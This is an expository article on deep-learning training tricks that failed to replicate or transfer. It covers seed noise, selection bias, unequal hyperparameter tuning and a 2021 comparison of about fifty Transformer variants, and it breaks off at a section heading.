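# Training tricks in deep learning that failed to replicate or transfer

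## What a training trick is and how its benefit is measured

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the output fits the data. A training trick is a small change to that process, or to the design of the network, which its inventors claim gives better results for the same amount of computation. It might be a new way of updating the numbers, a different function inside a layer, or a method for removing the parts of a network that contribute least. Researchers have published a great many tricks, nearly always with a reported improvement. Many gave little or no improvement when other people tested them fairly or in a new setting.

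Estimating how many simple improvements remain in deep learning requires counting the tricks that failed as well as those that worked. Some successful tricks look almost trivial in hindsight. The ReLU activation replaces every negative number with zero, and a residual connection adds a layer's input back to its output. Each takes about a line of code. If many equally simple ideas failed, these successes are weaker evidence that many more easy gains remain. Forecasts of AI progress depend on such estimates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a central estimate that algorithms for pretraining (the main training run on raw data) become three times more efficient each year. Over four years, that multiplies "effective compute", the raw computation that would do the same job without the better algorithms, by about 80. How long such a pace can last, and whether AI systems could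 speed it up, depends partly on how many improvements remain and how often a promising one turns out to be real.

### Weights, loss and steps

The adjustable numbers are called weights, and even a small language model has a hundred million or more. It is trained on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, to assign a probability to each possible next token. The loss measures how badly it does this. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3.26 represents about the same uncertainty as a random choice among 26 equally likely tokens, since e^3.26 is roughly 26. Researchers usually report the loss on text kept out of training.

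For each weight, calculus gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The list of all these rates is the gradient. One training step computes the gradient g on a batch of text and moves every weight w a short way downhill:

w ← w − η · g

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The rule that turns gradients into steps is the optimizer, and the line above is the plainest one, stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The usual baseline for language models is AdamW. It keeps two running averages for every weight, m of the gradient and v of the squared gradient, and then applies

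w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λ · w

Dividing by √v evens out the steps between weights with large gradients and weights with small ones (ε only prevents division by zero). The last term, weight decay, pulls every weight a little toward zero.

The learning rate typically rises during a short warmup at the start of a run and then decays to a tenth of its peak or less. A high learning rate moves the weights quickly but keeps them fluctuating, and the loss often drops noticeably once the rate falls. A comparison halfway through a run can therefore rank two methods differently from a comparison at the end.

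Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the peak learning rate. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, searched over eight for AdamW alone: learning rate, weight decay, warmup length, the two averaging constants behind m and v, ε, a cap on the size of the gradient, and the batch size. Nobody can compute the best values in advance, so people find them by trial runs. The number of trial runs allowed for a method is its tuning budget.

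The measured benefit of a trick also depends on chance. A random seed fixes the starting weights and other random choices in a run, so the same method ends at a slightly different loss when the seed changes. Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, ran their unmodified baseline five times for an eighth of the full training length and got a mean loss of 2.182 with a standard deviation of 0.005. A single run with a trick that beats the baseline by less than this is only weak evidence that the trick helps.

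### The Transformer block

Most of the tricks that matter for language models alter the Transformer, the architecture that nearly all language models use. A Transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks, each with two main parts.

Attention lets information move between tokens. For each token, it computes a score against the other tokens, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and averages the other tokens' information using those proportions as weights. The feed-forward layer then works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies an activation function (ReLU in the original design) to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

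A residual connection and a normalization step, which rescales the vector to a standard size, surround both parts. If h is the vector, a block does this:

h ← h + Attention(Norm(h))
h ← h + FeedForward(Norm(h))

The original Transformer normalized after the addition. Moving normalization in front, as above, made training more effective, and in 2021 Fedus and colleagues described the change as universal. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the model also needs a positional encoding, a signal that marks each token's position. A typical architectural trick replaces one of these pieces (the activation, the normalization, the positional encoding, or the form of attention) and leaves the rest unchanged.

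### Two measures of benefit

One can compare two methods by their final losses at equal compute, or by the compute each needs to reach the same loss. Experiments usually produce the loss difference, but the saving in compute is easier to interpret because compute is a resource that training uses up. Speedup is the compute the baseline needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute the new method needs, so a speedup of 1.25 means that the baseline needs 25 percent more compute.

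The resources used in training can be measured in several ways, and the choice can create or erase a gain. Wen and colleagues count training tokens because, with a good implementation, matrix-based optimizers (which transform a weight matrix's gradient as a whole instead of entry by entry) add less than 10 percent overhead to each step. This is reasonable for large gains, but a 1.1× speedup in tokens disappears if every step takes 10 percent longer. The AlgoPerf benchmark instead measures the seconds needed to reach a target result on fixed hardware. As *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) explains, it includes the tuning that each task requires and restricts what entrants can change, so that a faster data pipeline or a different model isn't mistaken for a better training algorithm. One target in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) is an error rate of about 22.6 percent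 for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, within a base budget of 49,918 seconds, or just under 14 hours.

To convert a loss difference into a speedup you need the baseline's loss curve. Wen and colleagues fitted this one to their AdamW runs:

L = 21.43 · N^(−0.1555) + 276.4 · D^(−0.2804) + 1.732

N is the number of parameters (another word for weights), D is the number of training tokens, and 1.732 is the loss that would remain however large both became. Take a model with 300 million parameters and 6 billion tokens. That is 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the amount that makes best use of a given compute budget, and the field calls it a Chinchilla ratio of 1 after the model that popularized it. With N fixed, the first and last terms are constants that sum to 2.762, which leaves a simple power law:

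L(D) = 2.762 + 276.4 · D^(−0.2804)

At 6 billion tokens the power-law term is 0.501 and the loss is 3.263. Now suppose that a new trick reaches 3.233 on the same 6 billion tokens, an improvement of 0.03. For AdamW to match it, the power-law term has to shrink from 0.501 to 0.471, and D has to grow by a factor of

(0.501 / 0.471)^(1 / 0.2804) ≈ 1.25

AdamW would need about 7.5 billion tokens, so the speedup is 1.25. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) calls this ratio the token-equivalent speedup.

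AdamW needs 25 percent more data to make up a loss difference of less than one percent because the exponent is small, which makes the curve so flat that even a slight drop in loss takes a lot of extra training. Errors in the loss are magnified in the same way. A chance difference of 0.005, the size of the seed noise above, would shift the speedup by about 4 percent. The speedup that matches a given loss difference also depends on the position on the curve. At 48 billion tokens, the same 0.03 would correspond to a speedup of about 1.5, so comparing raw loss differences from different papers is not very informative.

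The compute-equivalent gain is closely related to the speedup. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defined it to compare very different improvements on one scale. If a model with the improvement is trained with compute C, and a model without it would need an estimated C′ to perform equally well, the gain is C′/C. Both models should use their compute optimally, so the model without the improvement can be larger as well as trained on more data. In the example, if model and data grow together at 20 tokens per parameter, AdamW reaches 3.233 with about 1.22 times the compute, slightly less than the 1.25 times it needs when the model size is fixed.

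Neither number is fixed. Davidson and colleagues caution that a gain of 5 on one benchmark may not be as useful overall as five times the compute. Estimates vary even for rotary positional encoding, a well-established trick. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that it improved training efficiency by 44 percent over the original Transformer's encoding on a 3.6-million-parameter model, and they cite other estimates of 70 percent and of 10 to 30 percent. They expect the effect to depend on the length of the text sequences, which was only 128 tokens in their runs. Some gains also change with the amount of compute, so a single figure for such a gain holds only at the budget where it was measured.

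### How a reported gain can fail

A gain replicates if it appears again in the original setting, and it transfers if it persists in a different codebase, task, model size or training length. A trick can do either and still be useless to a particular user, so it helps to distinguish three kinds of failure.

In the simplest case, the gain never existed, and someone mistook the result of a lucky seed or a bug for a real effect. The short runs by Fedus and colleagues show how easily this could happen. A network with the GeLU activation, a smoothed version of ReLU, averaged a loss of 2.179 against the baseline's 2.182, but both reached 1.838 by the end of full training. New seeds or a longer run are usually enough to expose a false gain of that size.

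A weak baseline is harder to catch because the gain replicates. Anyone who reruns the original code will find the new method ahead every time, since the baseline is still badly tuned, and only retuning it reveals the problem. In the sweep by Wen and colleagues, AdamW began at a loss of 3.298 on a 300-million-parameter model. Doubling the warmup brought the loss to 3.282, and halving the batch size brought it to 3.263. By the curve above, those two changes together equal a speedup of about 1.27 times. A new optimizer that was no better than AdamW but had been tuned that much would therefore look 27 percent faster than AdamW at its starting values. On a 100-million-parameter model, trained with a recipe that many optimizer papers had copied from GPT-3, tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast.

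The remaining possibility is that a gain is real but confined to its original setting. The optimizer Adam, AdamW's close predecessor, is a mild example. It is standard for Transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues found AdamW about 1.67 times as efficient as SGD on the Transformers they trained. Yet they note that most of the best LSTMs, the recurrent networks that came before Transformers in language modeling, used SGD or another older optimizer. Neither choice was a mistake, because the benefit came from the combination of optimizer and architecture.

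A failed transfer is also the most ambiguous of these results, because several causes produce the same disappointing number. The trick may depend on something in its original setting, but the tester may equally have introduced a bug while reimplementing it or run it with hyperparameters that suit the baseline.

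## How chance, selection and unequal tuning create false gains

Most false gains come from ordinary research practice rather than dishonesty. A researcher with a new idea tries several versions of it, keeps the one with the lowest loss and reports its lead over the baseline. Even if none of the versions has any effect, one will have the lowest loss by chance, and its lead can be mistaken for a real improvement.

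### The best of several useless variants

Suppose a researcher tests ten variants and none has any effect. Each one's final loss is the baseline's average loss plus a random error, say a normal one with standard deviation σ. The chance that a single variant beats the average by less than xσ is Φ(x), the cumulative normal distribution, so the chance that all ten fall short of that mark is Φ(x)^10. This equals one half at x = 1.50, which means that the best of the ten has an even chance of beating the average by 1.5 standard deviations or more. The expected lead of the best of N variants, in standard deviations, is

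E(N) = ∫ x · N · Φ(x)^(N−1) · φ(x) dx

where φ is the bell curve. It comes to 1.54 for 10 variants, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* reports seed noise of 0.005 in the loss. With that much noise, the best of ten useless variants would seem to lower the loss by 0.0077, and the best of twenty by 0.0093. On the AdamW curve from the last section, at 300 million parameters and 6 billion tokens, those reductions correspond to speedups of about 1.06x and 1.07x. On average, the apparent gain would disappear if the best variant were retrained with a new seed.

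Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, measured how much luck affects accuracy in image classification, where researchers commonly report a single run. He trained the same nine-layer network 10,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 90.02 percent with a standard deviation of 0.23, but the worst seed gave 89.01 and the best 90.83. Picard notes that the field widely treats a gap of that size as an argument for publication at a selective conference. In 500 runs of twice the length, accuracy averaged 90.70 percent, and the standard deviation was still 0.20. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, he fine-tuned three pretrained networks with 50 seeds each, and the best and worst seeds still differed by about half a point.

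Picard worries that researchers unknowingly run a smaller version of a 10,000-seed search. Even a harmless edit to the code can change the random numbers, so researchers who test ideas by trial and error also test different seeds. His networks were well below the state of the art, and he expects better ones to vary less between seeds.

Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable, but the chosen seed may still be a lucky one. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) classed this practice as a risky use of seeds and found risky uses in more than half of 85 language-processing papers.

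The program that implements an idea is another source of luck. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had automated agents write several programs from the same specification, then compared the selected program with fresh ones. Across 31 classification tasks, the selected code scored about 0.4 accuracy points higher. This evidence is fragile, because in one analysis restricted to programs that followed the specification, the lead nearly vanished when the researchers dropped a single task.

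Selection can also produce false gains by favoring versions that score well by chance on the evaluation data. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this with GEPA, a method that rewrites a language model's instructions and keeps the versions that score well. When GEPA chose among versions using only 16 validation examples, the winner's validation score showed a gain of 25 points on each of two tasks, but the gains on fresh examples were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 validation examples, the validation gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points, compared with 0.8 and 1.9 on fresh examples, so the larger set still overstated the gains by a factor of about two to four.

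### Seed noise in language-model pretraining

Pretraining runs are expensive, so most large-scale comparisons use one seed. This is safe only if the gain is large compared with the noise between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained groups of five models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied, so controlling one source of randomness removes little of the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.0082, two runs of the same method will differ in final loss by more than 0.0116 about a third of the time.

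Larger models may be less noisy. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three separately sampled pools of text and got standard deviations between 0.0002 and 0.003, depending on the batch size and other settings. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models grew more alike across seeds late in training, while those of smaller models did not. But three runs per setting are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, and these experiments differ in many ways besides model size.

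With a few seeds, training goes badly wrong, and if the only baseline run is one of these outliers, almost any new method will look good beside it. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) examined 50 pretraining runs, ten seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Training was highly consistent overall, but some runs were outliers. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), two of four runs that differed only by seed diverged, meaning that the loss shot up and stayed up. Those runs used deliberately corrupted text, and none of 20 seeds diverged on clean text at any model size studied.

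Researchers with limited compute have to choose between more seeds and more tuning. *SPICE* (2026) used one seed per configuration, put the compute into hyperparameter tuning and reported losses to two decimal places. It cites an earlier study of 134-million-parameter models in which the standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.011. Using one seed therefore seems reasonable for a gain of 0.05 but not for one of 0.01. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for nearly every setting, at sizes up to 3.1 billion parameters. For one constraint on the weights, it could therefore rule out any improvement larger than 0.0049 at the smallest training budget and 0.0003 at the largest.

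Researchers can also estimate the noise floor without extra training by measuring how much benchmark scores fluctuate over the last few checkpoints of a single run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that this fluctuation tracked the noise across seeds, both from starting weights (R² of 0.82) and from data order (R² of 0.86).

### Many tests at once

A significance test at the 5 percent level limits the chance that a useless trick passes to one in twenty. That limit applies to each test separately. If someone tests 19 useless tricks independently, the chance that at least one passes is

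1 − 0.95^19 ≈ 0.62

The tests usually share a baseline, so their results are not independent. If the baseline run scores low by chance, several useless tricks can pass at once.

Each extra benchmark also adds another chance of a false gain. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training first on artificial bracket sequences helped 3-billion-parameter models, using three seeds. The average gain over its downstream tasks stayed between 1.7 and 1.9 points across seeds, but the effect on BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgment, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. A paper with one seed and a free choice of benchmarks could have reported an improvement in grammatical judgment.

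The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. With 19 tests, each trick must pass at 0.26 percent, so many real but modest gains will fail. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) compared rules by which AI agents accept revisions to their own systems, with 30 runs per rule. Taking the best-scoring candidate each time produced a true improvement of 7.04 points on average, although some of the accepted revisions were false gains (3 of 14 in one run). A Bonferroni-style rule produced only 2.35 points and accepted nothing in some runs, while the paper's own, less severe correction produced 7.02. Picking the top scorer can therefore improve a system even though it is weak evidence that any particular change helped.

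### What the publication filter does

Readers see mainly the tricks that passed. The share of these that are real depends on three numbers: the prior p, which is the share of all tested tricks that really help; the power w, which is the chance that a real trick passes the test; and the false-positive rate α, the chance that a useless one passes. Real tricks that pass make up a fraction p·w of everything tested, and useless tricks that pass make up (1 − p)·α, so

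share of reported gains that are real = p·w / (p·w + (1 − p)·α)

Suppose researchers test 1,000 tricks, of which 100 help, using tests with 80 percent power and a 5 percent false-positive rate. Eighty of the useful tricks would pass, along with 45 of the 900 useless ones, so only 80 of the 125 reported gains, or 64 percent, would be real. This assumes honest tests and one attempt per trick, and the percentage falls quickly when either assumption fails or when fewer tricks help.

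| Situation | Prior | Power | False-positive rate | Real share of reported gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10% | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| Gains small compared with the noise | 10% | 20% | 5% | 31% |
| Real tricks rarer | 2% | 80% | 5% | 25% |
| Five attempts per trick, best one reported | 10% | about 100% | 23% | 33% |
| One run each, any lead counts, large real gains | 10% | about 100% | 50% | 18% |

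The case in the last row is plausible. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) studies public contests in which a submission that beats the best score becomes the new baseline. If the submission and the baseline are each run once, with normal noise and no required margin, a change that does nothing passes half the time. Such a check accepted a renamed variable, which cannot affect the result, 8 times in 20 on the paper's own training runs.

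*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined existing logs of AI agents trying to train a small language model faster. Of the results that the agents read as improvements, only 16 percent beat the best result so far in that run, but 91 percent were used as a basis for later experiments, so false gains passed into later work. The closeness of 16 percent to the table's last row proves little, because the share of real improvements among everything the agents tried is a different quantity.

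Selective reporting also inflates real gains. Suppose a trick truly lowers the loss by 0.005, which is one standard deviation of the noise. A researcher tests it with a single run and reports it only if the run beats a precisely known baseline average by 1.645 standard deviations (the 5 percent level for a one-sided test). The trick passes 26 percent of the time, and the measured gain in those cases averages 2.25 standard deviations, or about 0.011. A careful replication that finds half the published effect may therefore have confirmed a real but small gain.

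*A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) suggests that competition over standard datasets may lead people to publish only their best results. It cites a critique from the same year by Sculley and others, who argued that rigor in machine learning may not have kept pace with the speed of its results, and that this had slowed progress in some cases. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues argued for organized competitions as the remedy.

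### Extra tuning for the new method

Running more seeds averages out chance but doesn't correct for unequal tuning. Suppose the new method and the baseline are actually the same algorithm, and a researcher tries 50 hyperparameter settings for the new method and 5 for the baseline. Each of the 55 trials is equally likely to be the best, so the "new" method wins with probability 50/55, or 91 percent. If the choice of settings spreads the final loss with a standard deviation of 0.02, the expected lead is (2.25 − 1.16) × 0.02, or about 0.022. On the AdamW curve, that lead is equivalent to a speedup of 1.17.

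A researcher can create a false gain unintentionally by spending months tuning a new method while taking the baseline's settings, or even its score, from an older paper. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that hyperparameter choice, starting weights and data sampling all markedly affect benchmark results.

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tested whether unequal tuning could explain a series of published gains. They retuned the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, and two newer designs with better published results. These were the Recurrent Highway Network (RHN) and NAS, a design found by an automated search over thousands of candidates. An automatic tuner adjusted the learning rate, weight decay, several forms of dropout (which randomly switches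 off parts of the network during training) and the division of parameters between parts of the model. It ran until the results seemed to stop improving, which took about 1,500 trials for one LSTM. The table gives perplexity (e raised to the loss per word) on test text, where lower is better. The retuned models have 24 million parameters, and the published ones have 24 to 28 million.

| Architecture | Penn Treebank, as published | Penn Treebank, retuned | Wikitext-2, retuned |
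|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The oldest design moved from last place to first. To check whether chance explained the results, Melis and colleagues retrained the best models with new random seeds. The noise was about 0.4 perplexity on Penn Treebank and 0.5 on Wikitext-2, and they concluded that a gap of 1.0 was robust. The runs chosen by the tuner were about one standard deviation better than the average rerun, so selection had inflated their scores only slightly.

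Tuning on the wrong dataset raised perplexity far more. An LSTM with settings chosen for Penn Treebank had a perplexity of 76.3 on Wikitext-2, compared with 65.9 after tuning on Wikitext-2. This difference is larger than the one between the best and worst architectures on that dataset.

The result has limits. On Enwik8, a character-level dataset, LSTM and RHN practically tied, though the models trained for about a tenth as long as in the original RHN work. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their setup favored LSTMs, but they thought it more likely that RHN improved less because its inventors had already tuned it well. Either way, RHN's published lead over LSTMs was not evidence that its architecture was better.

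Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, had earlier compared the standard LSTM with eight variants on speech, handwriting and music. Each variant changed one thing, such as removing one of the gates that control what the network writes to memory, keeps or outputs. Each of the nine designs got 200 random hyperparameter trials on each dataset, for a total of 5,400 runs and nearly 15 years of processor time. They compared the best 20 trials for each design, with a Bonferroni correction for eight tests, and no variant was significantly better than the standard design. Removing the forget gate or the output activation hurt performance on all three datasets. Two simplifications made no significant difference to performance, so they are useful for saving computation.

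The learning rate explained more than two thirds of the variation in test performance on each dataset. Tuning it for only one variant could easily have made that variant look best. However, six of the eight variants only removed a part, so the study is better evidence about which parts an LSTM needs than about how often new inventions work.

### Three ways to run a fair test

Anyone who compares methods has to decide how to set each one's hyperparameters, and every way of doing so favors some methods over others. (The runs also have to finish, since a lead halfway through may not last.)

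Comparing methods with a shared recipe, meaning the same settings for all of them, takes the least compute. One run per trick may be enough for a first look, so a laboratory can test dozens. The recipe usually comes from earlier work with the baseline and suits it, which puts a new method at a disadvantage if it needs different settings, such as a lower learning rate. The problem is worst for optimizers, because the same learning rate can produce a very different step under a different update rule. A shared recipe can also favor the new method. If the shared learning rate is half the best value for the baseline, a trick that happens to double the size of the updates will lower the loss, but so would doubling the learning rate.

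An equal tuning budget, as in the work of Greff and colleagues, removes the most obvious unfair advantage, but it still favors methods with few hyperparameters or forgiving ones. Suppose each hyperparameter works well over a quarter of the range searched, and a method needs all of them right. A random trial succeeds with probability 1/16 for two hyperparameters and 1/256 for four. Twenty trials then find a good combination 72 percent of the time with two hyperparameters and 8 percent of the time with four. The search ranges can also favor a familiar baseline, because people know roughly where it works and can search close to that region. Equal numbers of trials do not remove this advantage. For a user who can run only twenty trials, though, it is reasonable to prefer methods that are easy to tune.

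The third protocol tunes each method until it stops improving, as Melis and colleagues did. This comes closest to comparing the methods at their best, and it is the least likely to produce a false gain from a poorly tuned baseline. However, it favors methods whose good settings are too hard to find with a normal amount of tuning, and it misses the advantage of a trick whose main benefit is working without much tuning. Deciding when improvement has stopped also takes judgment, since a search can stall before it reaches the best settings. The protocol needs so much compute that it is mostly limited to small models, so it is unclear whether the ranking holds for large ones.

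The protocols can give different results for the same trick without either result being wrong. A trick that beats the baseline under a shared recipe but only matches it after full tuning was probably making up for a poor setting. It is still useful to people who don't have the resources to tune, but it adds nothing for a laboratory that already tunes its baseline well.

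## About fifty Transformer variants tested under one recipe in 2021

By early 2021 researchers had been publishing improvements to the Transformer for more than three years, yet the most widely used models contained few of them. Fedus and colleagues at Google (later papers usually cite the study under Sharan Narang's name) considered two explanations. The original design might have left little to improve, or the improvements might have worked only in the settings where their inventors tested them. To test these explanations, the team rebuilt dozens of variants in one codebase and trained them with a shared recipe.

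### The baseline and the recipe

The baseline was an encoder-decoder Transformer with 223 million parameters, the base size of Google's T5 model. A 12-layer encoder read the whole input, and a 12-layer decoder then produced the output token by token. The baseline already improved on the original Transformer by applying normalization before each part of a block and by using relative attention, which encodes the distance between two tokens instead of each token's absolute position.

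For pretraining, the team removed short spans from passages of C4, a large collection of English web text, and trained each model to fill them in. The losses are therefore not comparable with those of next-token models. Every variant trained for 524,288 steps of 65,536 tokens, about 34 billion tokens in total. All used the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule except two initialization schemes, Rezero and Fixup, which did badly with the standard optimizer and were trained with Adam instead. The team also tried to keep either the number of parameters or the number of arithmetic operations close to the baseline's.

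The team gave each variant, like the baseline, five short runs to measure how much its results varied between runs, but trained each variant to the end only once. They then fine-tuned (further trained) each model on three tasks: SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests; XSum, a summarization task; and WebQuestions, a set of questions the model had to answer without looking anything up. Separately, they trained each design from scratch to translate English into German and scored it with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

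| Model | Parameters (millions) | Training steps per second | Final loss | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 223 | 3.50 | 1.838 | 26.62 |
| SwiGLU | 223 | 3.53 | 1.789 | 27.02 |
| RMSNorm | 223 | 3.68 | 1.821 | 27.14 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,100 | 3.18 | 1.758 | 26.81 |
| Evolved Transformer | 217 | 3.09 | 1.863 | 26.58 |
| Universal Transformer | 84 | 0.88 | 2.053 | 23.91 |

SwiGLU changes the feed-forward layer. For a token vector x, the ordinary layer and its replacement, as Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, defined it, are

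ordinary: max(0, xW₁) W₂
SwiGLU: (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

where Swish(z) is z times a sigmoid of z (a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1) and ⊗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. One product, xW, thus acts as a gate that scales the other. Because this layer has three matrices instead of two, Shazeer cut its inner width from 3,072 to 2,048, which leaves the number of parameters unchanged. Other gated linear units use a different function in place of Swish.

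Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by their root mean square. The Switch Transformer replaces a feed-forward layer with many parallel ones, called experts, and sends each token to one of them, so the model has about five times as many parameters but does only 5 percent more arithmetic. The Evolved Transformer came from an automated search that started with the original Transformer and added convolutions, which combine neighboring tokens. The Universal Transformer applies one block repeatedly instead of stacking different blocks, and a halting rule determines when to stop refining each token.

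### How many variants won

The main results cover 51 variants, and the number of successes depends heavily on the criterion.

| Criterion | Variants that pass |
|---|---|
| Higher SuperGLUE score than the baseline | 28 |
| Lower final loss | 15 |
| Lower final loss by more than 0.014 | 10 |
| Lower final loss with no extra parameters and no slower training | 6 |
| Better final loss and better scores on all four tasks | 6 |

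Fifteen variants had a lower final loss than the baseline, one tied with it and 35 did worse. The 15 represent about eight ideas, since several share one. Five are gated linear units, two are versions of the Synthesizer (which adds a learned pattern to attention), two use experts, and two change how the model shares its embeddings, the tables that convert between tokens and vectors. The rest are RMSNorm, a deeper and narrower network with 18 layers, a more elaborate output layer called a mixture of softmaxes, and product key memory, which adds a large table of learned vectors for the model to look up.

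Eight of the 15 winners had more parameters than the baseline. The mixture of softmaxes ran 36 percent slower, and product key memory ran 14 times slower, though Fedus and colleagues attributed its operation count to an inefficient implementation. Only two ideas, gated linear units (five variants) and RMSNorm, lowered the loss without adding parameters or slowing training.

Some of the other leads were also small enough to be noise. If single runs vary as much at the end of training as they did in the short runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.005, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.007. Five winners led by less than twice that, or 0.014: the 18-layer network, the two Synthesizers and the two embedding changes.

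The team repeated most of the experiments with a baseline that used learned absolute positions instead of relative attention, and reported the results in an appendix. Twelve of the 15 winners also beat the new baseline. The 18-layer network and the two embedding changes, which had originally led by 0.011 or less, fell behind it. SwiGLU's lead grew from 0.049 to 0.059, while RMSNorm's shrank from 0.017 to 0.009.

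More than half of the variants scored above the baseline on SuperGLUE, which seems to contradict the headline finding that most modifications don't help. The most likely explanation is that the baseline scored low on that test. Replacing ReLU with GeLU did not change the final loss but raised the SuperGLUE score from 71.7 to 75.8. In Shazeer's earlier experiments, the same replacement added only 0.2 points. Fedus and colleagues did not measure the noise in the fine-tuning tasks, so a difference of a few points on one of them is weak evidence.

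Pretraining loss predicted task performance fairly well, but not perfectly. Across variants, the rank correlation between loss and task score was 0.87 for SuperGLUE, 0.80 for XSum and 0.69 for WebQuestions. Transparent attention, which adds weighted shortcuts through the encoder, had a final loss only 0.036 higher than the baseline's but scored 54.3 on SuperGLUE. On translation it slightly beat the baseline. It also matched the baseline's loss in the short runs, so those runs alone would not have revealed the problem.

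By loss, then, the headline holds: 71 percent of the variants failed to beat the baseline. That percentage is not a failure rate for published improvements in general, because the 51 include alternatives that nobody had proposed as an advance, such as a network with only six layers. Others had a different purpose. The Funnel Transformer shortens the sequence as it passes through the encoder, which cut the arithmetic from 11.1 to 1.9 trillion operations, and its loss of 1.918 came from the same number of training steps as the baseline's. With equal arithmetic it might have done better. (In practice it trained only 23 percent faster per step.)

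### Why so few variants helped

Fedus and colleagues discussed five possible explanations and rejected four. They doubted that their codebase was too unusual, because one of the original Transformer's inventors had written the implementation and researchers had used it for several state-of-the-art models. Their reproduction of the original Transformer scored 25.52 BLEU, close to the published 25.8. This is good evidence that the baseline was sound but weaker evidence about the variants, because a codebase's defaults can suit the standard model but work poorly for a new one.

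They also doubted that they had chosen the wrong tasks, since theirs covered classification, summarization, question answering and translation. But all their models were encoder-decoders, and that can matter. *Primer* (So et al., 2021) used an automated search to find an architecture for decoder-only models, which predict the next token and have no encoder. The resulting architecture, also called Primer, matched a strengthened Transformer on that task with about half the compute. In an encoder-decoder that filled in missing text, it was only as good as the strengthened Transformer. If the 2021 comparison had included Primer, it might have looked like another trick that added nothing to SwiGLU and RMSNorm.

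Implementation errors were another possible explanation. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and six replied, all confirming that it was correct. The paper later says the creators confirmed the code "in all cases", but this is true only of the six who replied. A few undetected bugs could remain, but explaining 35 losses would require a great many.

The most serious objection is that fixed hyperparameters handicapped the variants, since a shared recipe tends to favor the baseline. Fedus and colleagues answered that a useful modification should work without careful tuning, and that if sensitivity were the problem, at least a few variants would have happened to suit the settings. The second argument is fairly weak, because the settings came from T5 and were not a random draw. The first is easier to defend, but it is a judgment about usefulness and does not show how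 well each variant could perform with tuning.

To check whether the shared recipe had put variants at a disadvantage, the researchers tuned one of them, the Universal Transformer. They chose it because its inventors had reported that it beat the ordinary Transformer and because it had many settings to adjust. After 65,536 steps with the shared recipe, its loss was 2.40, compared with 2.182 for the baseline. The researchers then tried 25 configurations, changing the number of repetitions, the functions inside the repeated block, the learning-rate schedule and the width. Only two beat the first attempt, and the best reached 2.265, closing about 60 percent of the gap. The settings that worked cut the repetitions from 16 to 2 and made the model slightly larger, so most of the improvement came from reducing the repetition that distinguished the design.

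This makes it unlikely that poor tuning alone explains the Universal Transformer's failure, but it is weaker evidence about the other variants. Tuning lowered the Universal Transformer's loss by 0.135, and 25 of the 36 variants that did not beat the baseline finished within 0.135 of it, so some of them might have won after similar tuning. Their chances were probably worse than this comparison suggests, since tuning would have improved the baseline too and the Universal Transformer started so far behind that it had more room to gain. Still, 25 trials on the Evolved Transformer, which finished only 0.025 behind the baseline, would have tested the objection better.

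Fedus and colleagues rejected these explanations and concluded that Transformer modifications often do not transfer across implementations and applications. They cited the limited adoption of most variants as support. But they never reran a variant in its inventors' code, so we can't tell from their results whether the reported gains were real but limited to the original setup or never existed.

### The advantage of the home codebase

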